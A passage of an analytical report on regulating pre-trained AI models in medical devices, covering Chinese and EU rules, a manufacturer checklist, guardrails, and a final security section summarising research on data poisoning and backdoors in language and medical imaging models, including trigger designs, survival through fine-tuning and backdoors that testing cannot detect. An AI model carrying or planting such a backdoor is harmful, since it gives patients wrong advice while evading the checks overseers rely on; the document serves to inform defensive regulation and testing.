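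The lack of pass marks makes sense because how well a model needs to perform depends on its intended use, which the supplier usually does not know. For example, a tool that finds 80% of tumours might be useful as a second reader but dangerous as the only one. The right measure also varies with use. St John Lynch and colleagues point out that overall accuracy can be the wrong measure for cancer detection, where the priority is not to miss a real case.

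Pass marks would be more feasible for a narrower class of model, such as networks for chest X-rays. Yan and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind, since they describe their standard as a basis for later quality requirements on particular kinds of model.

A declared performance figure may not carry over to a new task, even when the model was already adapted for medicine. St John Lynch and colleagues describe how Swedish researchers used SweDeClin-BERT, a language model adapted to Swedish clinical notes, to find adverse drug reactions in patient records. The researchers reached an F1 score of around 0.8 only after a lot more fine-tuning and labelling. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The researchers could not have worked out how much extra work they would need from a declaration of the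 model's earlier performance on clinical notes.

### Why adversarial security is only "encouraged"

The restatement uses weaker language for one characteristic, adversarial security, which covers resistance to inputs deliberately altered to mislead the model, such as an image with changes too small for a radiologist to notice. The supplier "is encouraged to declare" adversarial security, but "should declare" the model's robustness, efficiency and repeatability.

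The standard nevertheless has a test for resistance to misleading inputs. The evaluator generates such inputs, either with full access to the model's weights or by sending it queries from outside, and checks whether the model gives wrong results. If the supplier has made no claim about resistance, the evaluator has nothing to compare the results with, and the manufacturer would have to decide how much resistance is enough.

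This leniency matters more for the discharge assistant than for the X-ray tool. An attacker would usually need to get into the hospital's network to tamper with an X-ray on its way to the triage tool. The assistant takes free text from anyone who has the app, and a patient could cause it to give bad advice without meaning to.

The tests in St John Lynch and colleagues' restatement of the Chinese standard also leave out two other threats, data poisoning and backdoors. Data poisoning is the corruption of training data so that the model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it, so a backdoored model could pass every test case that lacks the trigger. Elsewhere in their paper, St John Lynch and colleagues argue that checks for data poisoning should be required.

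For privacy, the evaluator reviews the supplier's protective measures instead of trying to extract training data from the model. One such measure is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. The evaluator can confirm that a supplier used the technique, but may not be able to tell whether the supplier used it well.

### What China has added since

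China is preparing a national version as part of GB/T 47941, a series on the quality of AI medical devices. It published the first part on 30 July 2026. Cisema's *China Releases First National Standard for Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices* reports that this part covers only terminology and takes effect on 1 August 2027. The part on pre-trained models is under development, along with others on datasets, data labelling, traceability, synthetic data and checks at installation.

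The national series is also only recommended. Cisema, a consultancy that helps foreign companies register devices in China, says such standards are important technical benchmarks in practice. Cisema has an interest in companies taking the standards seriously, but a manufacturer hoping for a smooth review would probably follow them anyway. The new part on pre-trained models would be an obvious place to strengthen the wording on adversarial security or add a check for poisoned data.

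China has also set up a national working group on standards for smart medical devices, which NMPA manages (*The General Administration of Market Supervision has approved the establishment*, 2026). Its field includes medical robots and brain-machine interfaces as well as AI devices.

A separate Chinese standard addresses the supplier's own conduct during training, which YY/T 1833.5 deliberately leaves out. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), is a general cybersecurity standard for generative AI. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers how suppliers collect, process and use data for pre-training and fine-tuning.

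Compliance with that standard is not evidence of medical quality, because a language model could comply and still give poor advice about heart failure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated an earlier draft under the title *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. According to CSET's summary, the draft's idea of safety includes protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

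### The EU AI Act's duties on model suppliers

The EU instead put legal duties directly on some suppliers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products.

Under Article 53 of the Act, these suppliers must document how they trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training.

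The information for companies overlaps with the Chinese documents. It includes the architecture, the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), the input and output formats, what a company needs to integrate the model, and the type and origin of the training data. But the supplier doesn't have to state how well the model performs on medical or other tasks after fine-tuning, and no outside evaluator has to repeat the supplier's tests.

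The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Suppliers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Act therefore requires these suppliers to do something that the Chinese standard only encourages. But its rules on systemic risk address dangers to society at large, such as a model helping someone build weapons. A model that refuses to help with weapons may still mislead a patient about swollen ankles.

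A supplier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, does not have to prepare the documents for authorities or other companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models do almost nothing for the X-ray company. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if, roughly, its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The university group's network only turns X-rays into lists of numbers, so it is unlikely to qualify. Even if it did, its open release would probably exempt the group from writing the documents that the company needs.

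If the makers of the discharge assistant sold it in the EU, their supplier would have to give them documentation even if they had no bargaining power. If the assistant counted as a high-risk AI system, the two companies would also need a written agreement on what information and access the supplier provides.

Under the 2024 text, the duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. The Commission could fine suppliers from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to delay and simplify other duties, especially those for high-risk systems. The proposal left the documentation and security duties of general-purpose model suppliers unchanged.

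### International standards

At the end of 2025, St John Lynch and colleagues found a lot of related standards work. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organisations manage their use of AI, but it isn't specific to healthcare or to adopted models. A draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terminology, briefly mentioned transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but set no requirements for pre-trained models. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had a draft on evaluating the performance of machine learning devices. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, was working on requirements for generative AI.

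Three committees have been suggested for a project on pre-trained models in devices: the IEC's committee on medical equipment, the European committee on AI, and the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. A medical committee could tie the requirements to ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, which manufacturers already use, while a general AI committee would include more model suppliers.

China could also propose its own text internationally. In *我国已牵头制定25项医疗器械领域国际标准*, a November report for Chinese state television, 李 (2026) wrote that China had led the drafting of 25 international medical device standards, 11 published and 14 in progress. ISO accepted seven Chinese proposals in 2026, a record for the period. AI medical devices are among the fields covered, but the projects described in the report concern silk protein implants, pathogen genome reference databases and nerve repair materials.

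The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national device authorities, has drafted a *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). It covers AI-enabled devices from development to use and follows the forum's 2025 principles on good machine learning practice. Such a framework can make national regulators' expectations of manufacturers more consistent, but model suppliers are mostly outside those regulators' authority.

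A general security standard does address both sides. ETSI, a European standards organisation that began in telecommunications, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as a technical specification in April 2025. It later turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The requirements are based on a UK government code of practice and cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal. They are voluntary and apply across industries.

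To conform, a developer must publish hashes of the model files it releases, so that users can check they have the authentic version. It should also document the model's training data sources, limits and likely failures. An organisation that adopts a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and put safeguards in place.

This last requirement would suit the X-ray company's situation well. It needs no cooperation from the university group, but it would make the company explain why it used the group's network despite the missing information, not just write "none published" in its SOUP file. Because the standard counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, the company would also take on a developer's duties if it fine-tuned the network.

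### What a manufacturer would still have to do

If the university group complied with the whole Chinese standard and an evaluator confirmed every declaration, the X-ray company could answer FDA's draft questions about which dataset the group used and how the company obtained the model. It could also choose test hospitals that had contributed nothing to the training data. If the documents showed that the group had used only images of standing patients, the company could look for another model before spending money on this one.

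The company would still have to build and validate the triage tool. The group's declared figures describe the network either before the company fine-tunes it or after fine-tuning for the group's own example tasks. The company would need to decide how many collapsed lungs the tool may miss, test the finished tool on emergency patients, and plan for the misses that remain.

It would also have no regular source of information about faults. The standard covers one version of a model, assessed at one time, and the restated requirements do not require the supplier to maintain a list of faults. If another user found next year that the network fails on patients with pacemakers, the standard would not require the group to tell anyone.

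For the discharge assistant, a successful evaluation could go out of date as soon as the supplier changed the model. Even for online services that change over time, Yan and colleagues judge a specific version. They leave the handling of updates to the rules on changes to medical devices, which apply to the manufacturer.

China's regulator has kept checking manufacturers even with a model standard in place. 新浪网's *《人工智能医疗器械检查要点》发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes guidance on inspecting AI devices, which NMPA's inspection centre released on 10 November 2026. The main security risks in the guidance are data poisoning, backdoors, model theft and information leaks. The guidance covers device companies' own work, from defining product requirements to after-sales service, and the development, production and testing they contract out. A university network that a company downloaded for free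 does not clearly count as contracted development, since nobody commissioned it. But the company trains and sells the finished tool, so inspectors could still ask what the company did to look for a backdoor.

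## What extra controls and guidance would ask of the manufacturer

Even if a model's supplier has followed no standard, the device manufacturer can investigate the model's origin, test it, and limit what it can do inside the device. The second policy option would give manufacturers guidance on how to do this, and might require them to do it.

St John Lynch and colleagues append a detailed version to their paper as a 50-row checklist. Each row pairs a question for the manufacturer with a comment on what a good answer would contain. Many of the comments come from the Chinese standard, so the manufacturer would ask for much the same information that suppliers would declare under the standard.

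### Working through the checklist

The rows can serve as a procedure, though a company would do the work in a different order. The manufacturer first establishes whether its product contains a pre-trained model and, if so, where the model came from. It records the supplier and release number, describes the existing architecture, and explains how its own version will differ. The X-ray company, for example, would record which layers of the university's network it replaced.

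The manufacturer then compares the model's original task with the intended use. St John Lynch and colleagues illustrate why this matters with TELL 2.0, a tool that assesses cognitive decline from a patient's performance in reading, writing and recall tasks. Its developers built it on RoBERTa, a language model descended from BERT, and trained it in Spanish. A related product, MemoryTell, is meant to look for memory problems in English speakers. Slang, accent and shades of meaning may not carry over from Spanish to English, and a mistake could lead a healthy person to fear dementia.

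The manufacturer should also check which error score the supplier used in training and whether it needs a different one for fine-tuning. Suppose a manufacturer wants to outline small tumours on scans. If a tumour fills 1% of an image, a network that marks no tumour still labels 99% of the pixels correctly and would do well on a common score. Another score, called Dice loss, measures the overlap between the marked area and the real tumour, so it penalises that network heavily.

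In 22 of the 50 rows, the manufacturer has to state what level of documentation the supplier provides about things like the amount and quality of the training data, the training settings and the model's baseline performance. The manufacturer should also read the results of any red-teaming, in which the supplier's staff or hired experts try to get bad outputs from the model. Large suppliers such as Google, OpenAI and Meta publish some of these results.

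The manufacturer then tests whatever the documents do not establish. The tests largely match those in the Chinese standard, but the manufacturer judges the results against its own intended use instead of the supplier's claims. It should also have someone independent and competent look for bias, including bias that fine-tuning introduced. Fine-tuning can also make a network lose an old ability as it learns a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so good results from before fine-tuning may no longer hold.

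Lastly, the manufacturer records which of the supplier's performance claims it relies on, which it sets aside, and why. It also has to justify its choice of performance measures in terms of the clinical risk. This record would be a real improvement on a SOUP file alone.

The checklist has no rule for deciding when a model is unacceptable, so a manufacturer could complete all 50 rows, find most of the answers worrying, and still adopt the model. The rows also aren't ranked by importance. The type of activation function in each layer has a row, as does the quality of the training data, though data quality is far more likely to affect a patient. St John Lynch and colleagues expect manufacturers to decide what extra controls they need based on the model and the risk. This is reasonable for an experienced company but leaves a small one with a lot to work out.

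### What each manufacturer could answer alone

The table below shows how many rows the two example manufacturers could answer without any documents from their suppliers. Each manufacturer may use its own records, its own tests and any access it has to the model. Writing "the supplier provides nothing" does not count as an answer.

| Part of the checklist | Rows | X-ray tool | Discharge assistant |
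|---|---|---|---|
| The model, its training data and its original task | 23 | 10 | 3 |
| Quality characteristics, such as robustness | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Checks on the supplier's documents and claims | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Tests with difficult data | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Choice of performance measures | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 29 | 16 |

The totals are rough, because many rows contain several questions and another reader might classify half a dozen of them differently. Two rows don't apply to the X-ray tool, and six don't apply to the discharge assistant, mostly because its maker never fine-tunes the model.

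The X-ray company does fairly well because it holds the model file. It can work out the architecture from the file and the code that runs it, and it can fine-tune the network, feed it noisy images and time it on different computers. Nearly all of the 19 relevant rows it cannot answer concern how the university trained or documented the network. A good research paper or model card would fill most of those gaps.

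The maker of the discharge assistant can learn about its model almost only by sending it questions and judging the replies. It can't see the architecture, inspect the training data or change the hardware. If it sold the product in the EU, it could fill in a few more rows, including those on architecture and type of training data, from the documents that the AI Act requires of its supplier.

The checklist works best for a manufacturer that already has good access to the model. A manufacturer without that access can use the checklist to list exactly what it doesn't know. This helps in negotiations with a supplier, but the checklist doesn't oblige the supplier to reply.

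### Worst-case testing when documents are missing

If the information isn't available, St John Lynch and colleagues want the manufacturer to take "a worst-case verification/validation approach", but they give no procedure. A sensible reading is that the manufacturer lists the missing facts, assumes the worst plausible case for each, and tests the product on that assumption.

The X-ray company doesn't know which patients appear in the university's training images, so it would assume that all of them were standing and test separately on patients lying down. It also doesn't know what equipment took the images, so it would assume none came from portable machines and test on every portable model its customers use. Since the university may have trained on any public collection of X-rays, the company would test only on unpublished hospital images.

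This is sound practice, but it can require many test cases. Suppose the company requires the tool to find at least 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs. A tool that finds exactly 95% has about a 1 in 20 chance of finding all of 59 collapsed lungs, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is roughly 0.05. The company therefore needs 59 cases with no misses to be 95% confident that the tool meets the requirement. If the tool misses one, the company needs 93 cases in total. It also needs a set of that size for each group of patients and each type of machine for which it wants the same assurance. Collapsed lungs are uncommon enough that a few partner hospitals would need time to supply hundreds of suitable images.

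The company might find it less work to email the university two questions than to test for every possible answer. Worst-case testing is therefore most burdensome for manufacturers whose suppliers have disappeared or refuse to answer questions.

For the discharge assistant, the worst case is much harder to define. Its maker could assume that the supplier never tested the model on heart failure and that the training data contained outdated drug advice. It would then need clinicians to check replies to a very wide range of questions. Having another language model judge the replies would save time, but the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), found that this is not enough as the only form of assurance. The finding comes from work on a National Health Service tool that summarises patients' records at discharge (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2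 Programme Report*, 2026).

This approach is also limited because a manufacturer can assume the worst only about facts it knows are missing. The X-ray company will think to ask about portable machines, but not to test for a peculiarity of the training data that nobody has noticed.

### Narrowing what the model can do

A manufacturer has less to test if the device limits what the model can do. The most drastic control is to leave the model out. In its April 2026 draft on the life cycle of AI devices, IMDRF suggests that manufacturers consider whether fixed rules would serve the purpose better than AI. St John Lynch and colleagues mention Ada, a symptom checker on sale in the EU, whose developers used their own medical knowledge base and reasoning algorithms instead of a general language model.

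A company that adopts a model can restrict the model's inputs. The X-ray software could read the label in each image file and pass the model only frontal chest images of adults, taken on machines the company has tested. All other images would stay in the ordinary queue.

The company can also restrict the software's output. If the software can move an image up the radiologist's list but never down, a patient whose collapsed lung it misses waits about as long as they would have without the tool. False alarms still delay other patients a little, and a radiologist who comes to trust the tool may be slower to open unflagged images, so the design doesn't remove the risk. But it limits the harm no matter who trained the network, and the company can build it without the university's help.

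Language models are harder to restrict in this way because they accept and produce almost any text. One solution is to let the model handle the conversation while ordinary software makes the clinical decision.

### UpDoc as an example

UpDoc, the insulin app with a conversation service and a separate dose calculator, seems to use this design. The file FDA (2025) published with the app's December 2025 clearance describes several limits on the calculated dose. The app cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It can lower a dose daily, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician.

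Suppose a patient on 20 units of insulin says that her blood sugar is 115 and the app records 150. The software might raise her dose when it should not, but the default limit would cap the dose at 24 units. That increase could still matter to her, but it is far less dangerous than letting a language model set any dose.

The fixed rules can fail because they act only on the information that reaches them. If the patient mentions in passing that she has been shaky and sweating, and the conversation software does not record a symptom, the app will not lock. Patients can also receive their instructions through the conversation, so the manufacturer has to make sure that the words match the calculated dose. Reading each value back to the patient for confirmation would catch some of these errors, but probably not a symptom that the software did not record.

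FDA's file on UpDoc is evidence of fixed rules around a conversation, but not of how FDA assesses a language model, because the file doesn't mention one. The model appears only in the company's own publicity, such as the June 2026 announcement described in McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics finds the same arrangement in UpDoc's patents, where a language model turns speech into structured entries and a clinical algorithm sets the dose, but the product UpDoc sells may differ from what it patented.

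The company tested the software, its security and its ease of use, but FDA's summary lists no clinical testing. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* reports that the founders had earlier led a randomised Stanford trial of a voice assistant for adjusting insulin. FDA compared the app with d-Nav, an older dose calculator that patients type their readings into. That comparison would have been much harder if a language model had chosen the dose.

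The discharge assistant could use the same design. Clinicians would write and approve a few dozen answers on topics such as missed tablets, swollen ankles and weight gain. The language model would only match each question to an answer, and the app would show the approved text or tell the patient to ring the ward. The model could still select the wrong answer, but because it would not generate new text for patients, the manufacturer would have a finite set of outputs to test.

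Restricting what a medical app can discuss would make it less appealing, since patients ask about all sorts of things. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants at the February 2026 workshop, which MHRA organised, worried that people frustrated by a heavily restricted app would turn to a general chatbot with no such limits. They still thought manufacturers should build in technical safeguards, because disclaimers alone offer too little protection. The report is not a statement of MHRA policy.

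### How well guardrails work on free text

Some products need a language model to write free-form text, and their manufacturers rely on guardrails, software that checks or corrects the model's inputs and outputs. The UK has some evidence on how well guardrails work from the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and companies try out the rules on real products.

One of the products was TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinician's notes. Its maker has registered it in the lowest risk class, as a documentation tool. If it began suggesting diagnoses, it would probably belong in a higher class and need more evidence. MHRA reports that its output appeared to go beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails, and in 20% with them.

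Halving the problem is worthwhile, but one note in five still goes beyond documentation, which is a lot for a product whose legal status depends on staying within its purpose. Not all of that output would be harmful or even wrong, because a correct diagnosis that the clinician never stated would also count.

The company looked at two of its safeguards more closely, first in a virtual environment and then on real consultations. One, which finds and removes invented content, worked in both. The other, which blocks attempts to manipulate the model through its input, greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the virtual tests. It had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the system and there was very little to block.

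This result is a problem for worst-case testing, because a manufacturer that concentrates on the worst inputs it can think of may build a safeguard that passes every test but does nothing about the errors that arise in ordinary use. Manufacturers need to test both worst-case and ordinary inputs, and the maker of the discharge assistant should probably start with the routine questions that most patients will ask.

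MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026) explains that the companies themselves ran the tests and analysed the results. TORTUS's maker had an interest in showing that its guardrails worked, so its report that one did not work is more credible. Still, the figures come from one product and may not apply to an app that talks to patients.

Human review is another common safeguard, but participants in the same programme pointed out that clinicians may stop reading carefully when a system is nearly always right, and would then miss the rare mistake. TORTUS, for example, scored 0.989 for precision in real use, or about 99%. The discharge assistant's replies go straight to the patient without human review.

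### What regulators say about adopted models

IMDRF's draft includes a short version of the checklist for third-party and general-purpose models. It says manufacturers should treat such models as SOUP and manage their suppliers carefully. They should check the supplier's credibility, the model's origin and version history, how often the supplier updates it and how long the supplier promises to support it. They should document the model's known limits and likely biases. For generative models, they should also understand how much the output varies, how readily the model hallucinates and how much the output depends on the wording of the request.

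The draft covers the supplier's future conduct more fully than the checklist does. That conduct matters far more to the discharge assistant's maker than to the X-ray company.

When information is missing, IMDRF advises manufacturers to understand how the gaps might affect safety and to add controls such as human oversight and guardrails. This is less strict than the advice of St John Lynch and colleagues, who tell manufacturers to assume the worst. IMDRF also warns that general-purpose models are typically not trained on data that represents a device's patients, even when the supplier discloses what the data were. Fine-tuning can help. Regulators and users should then learn that the device contains such a model and what its limits are, which many hospitals would not otherwise know.

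The draft isn't binding. It describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide how much of it to adopt.

On 10 September, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its advice to the government on a new framework, and the government promised a separate response. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the government's announcement, says that the commission wants MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages, and compares this to learner drivers' L-plates. A restricted first stage could be a practical compromise for a manufacturer that cannot get full information from its supplier. It would provide evidence from real patients while exposing few of them to the risk. But the evidence would again be about the device's behaviour, and the manufacturer would know no more about the model's history.

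### How binding the controls would be

St John Lynch and colleagues propose publishing the checklist as a technical report, which would make it advisory. They would have to reword the row saying that an evaluation "shall be maintained", because a technical report contains no requirements. A technical specification can contain requirements, and standards bodies often use one when a subject is still changing too fast for a full standard. Neither has the force of law, and a full standard has it only if a law or regulation adopts it.

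| Instrument | Example | Position of a manufacturer that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | ISO/TR 24971, on how to apply the risk management standard ISO 14971 | Breaks no rule, though an assessor may ask what it did instead |
| Technical specification | ETSI's 2025 security requirements for AI | Cannot claim to conform, but breaks no law |
| International standard | IEC 62304 | Has to show by other means that its software is safe, often at some length |
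| Regulatory guidance | FDA's 2025 draft on AI devices | May take another approach that satisfies the law, at the risk of questions and delay |
| Binding rule | The US quality system rule, or Article 10 of the EU Medical Device Regulation | Breaks the law and may lose the right to sell the device |

UpDoc, for example, tested its product against IEC 62304 and three FDA guidance documents, all of which are voluntary. In the clearance letter, FDA reminded the company that it must comply with the quality system regulation, and that clearance did not mean the agency had found it compliant.

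Advisory documents can have more influence than their status suggests. ISO/TR 24971 is only a technical report, yet IMDRF lists it beside ISO 14971 among the references for manufacturers to consider. EU law also requires manufacturers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a published checklist from an international committee would be fairly good evidence of what that is. A notified body could ask the X-ray company why it had not used the checklist.

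A US reviewer would have less opportunity to ask before clearing a 510(k) device. The checklist would mostly reach companies that already worry about their models. A company that doesn't realise it has adopted a pre-trained model, as may be true of some at the Boston conference, is unlikely to look for a technical report on the subject.

St John Lynch and colleagues chose the advisory form to avoid adding to the industry's regulatory burden. This is hard to reconcile with their view that checks for data poisoning should be required, since a technical report cannot set requirements. They may see the report as a first step, as ETSI's technical specification was towards a European Standard. The next edition of IEC 62304 could also refer manufacturers to the checklist, but it is still some years away.

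FDA could act sooner by using the final version of its 2025 guidance to ask for a completed checklist with every application that involves a pre-trained model. This would still be a recommendation, but a reviewer would see the blank rows and could ask about them before the device reached a patient.

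## Security: what can be checked in a model, and by whom

St John Lynch and colleagues would make checks for data poisoning compulsory, but how well a manufacturer can check a model's security depends on where the problem arose. An attacker can tamper with the training data, the weights or the file that stores them, and later with the inputs to the finished device. Patient data can also leak from the model. Almost all the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers attacked models, so it shows what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries.

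### Poisoned training data

Suppliers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber and colleagues tested how a small amount of medical misinformation in that text affects a model. They used The Pile, a common training dataset that includes medical papers, and generated 150,000 fake medical articles with AI in 24 hours. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or parts of words) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. This meant replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens, which took about 2,000 articles.

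The increase is modest, but the most popular open benchmarks for medical language models could not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the New York health system where members of the team work. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that poisoned fine-tuning data also led to more harmful recommendations while scores on medical benchmarks stayed level.

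The misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted could appear without a trigger, so a tester who asked enough questions about vaccines could have found it. The maker of the discharge assistant could test for misinformation about heart failure drugs in the same way, if it thought to ask about the right drug.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then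 gibberish.

Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, though they made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's. This contradicts the assumption in earlier work that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

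Gibberish is easy for a model to learn and for users to notice. A backdoor that makes a model give plausible but wrong advice might need more poisoned documents, but Souly and colleagues leave that question open. Their numbers also apply only to language models. The university group behind the X-ray tool trained its network on images, and a stranger would find it harder to slip images into a hospital's archive than to publish a web page. If the group used public image collections, it relied on whoever assembled them to keep out tampered images.

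### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

A pre-trained model usually goes through more training before it reaches a patient. If training on clean data reliably erased backdoors, the X-ray company could remove one by fine-tuning without knowing it was there. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test the full sequence of training that turns a raw language model into a product.

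Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of three sizes on web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command chosen by the attacker. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompts on which it issued the command at least once.

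| Model size (parameters) | Trigger is ordinary text found on the target's computers | Trigger is a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and their scores on general ability tests were within a point of clean models' scores. Poison made up 0.1% of their training data, or 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

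Fine-tuning for an unrelated task doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted one in a general language model and then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had a backdoor, so testing accuracy on that task would not have revealed the backdoor.

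For medical models, the evidence is less direct. A 2024 pilot study, *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, showed that researchers could plant a backdoor in MedCLIP, which links chest X-rays to written reports. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) attacked MedCLIP and three other medical foundation models during prompt learning. Prompt learning takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a small set of numbers added to its text input. They tested each model on three sets of chest X-rays or tissue images. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

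Accuracy on normal images mostly stayed close to that of a clean model, though in one case it fell from 59% to 47%, which a careful tester would notice. Some of the poisoned prompts also worked on a different model from the one they were made for. A manufacturer should therefore be as careful with a prompt shared online as with a full set of weights.

Khan and colleagues never changed the weights, so their study cannot show whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive full fine-tuning on medical images. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a scenario, based on other research rather than an experiment of its own, in which a single poisoned imaging model reaches hundreds of institutions and keeps its backdoor through each one's fine-tuning.

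The X-ray company shouldn't rely on its fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from the network. If it retrains only the last few layers, the earlier layers stay as the university trained them. The retrained layers might no longer turn the trigger into a wrong answer, but fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this.

### Backdoors that no one can detect

The most worrying theoretical result concerns a malicious trainer, who has much more control than someone who plants documents on the web. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. The company delivers a classifier that looks normal, but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input to get whatever answer it wants.

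"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a company that trains a classifier for a customer can hide a backdoor in it if the customer can only test it by running inputs and checking the outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The company adds a component to the network that looks for a valid signature in the input and, if it finds one, determines the output. To trigger the backdoor by testing, the customer would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

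Having the weights would not help the customer find a triggering input. But someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

They also proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only certain simple networks, with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The malicious company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but rigs the random numbers. To tell these from genuine random numbers, the customer would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. A similar proof for another type of one-layer network uses a different assumption.

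The proof about fully visible weights doesn't apply to the X-ray network or the language model, because both have many layers and their suppliers trained all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call that result a proof of concept. If the assumptions are true, no laboratory can honestly offer a method that finds every backdoor in every kind of network, though some real backdoors may still be detectable.

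They also showed that a trainer can rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but standard training methods no longer change it. The X-ray company would probably notice this if it fine-tuned all the weights, but it might not if it only added new final layers, because those would train normally.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a more encouraging result about attackers who can plant a backdoor only by poisoning the training data. Such an attacker relies on the training process to learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, training could not have put it into the model.

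Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attacker and defender both reached accuracies of roughly 85% to 94% when the rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a manufacturer is unlikely to have any until someone has attacked its device. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

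### How often random tests find a trigger

If a trigger occurs in a share p of a device's inputs, the chance that n random tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million and the manufacturer runs 10,000 tests, the chance is about 1%. For a 95% chance, the manufacturer would need about 3 million tests.

Tests are more likely to include a common trigger. If one image in 1,000 contained the trigger, 10,000 test images would include ten on average. But the X-ray company might still not recognise the backdoor. If its tool misses 5 of every 100 collapsed lungs for ordinary reasons, a few more misses caused by a backdoor would look like the rest. Someone would have to examine the missed images and notice that some shared a feature.

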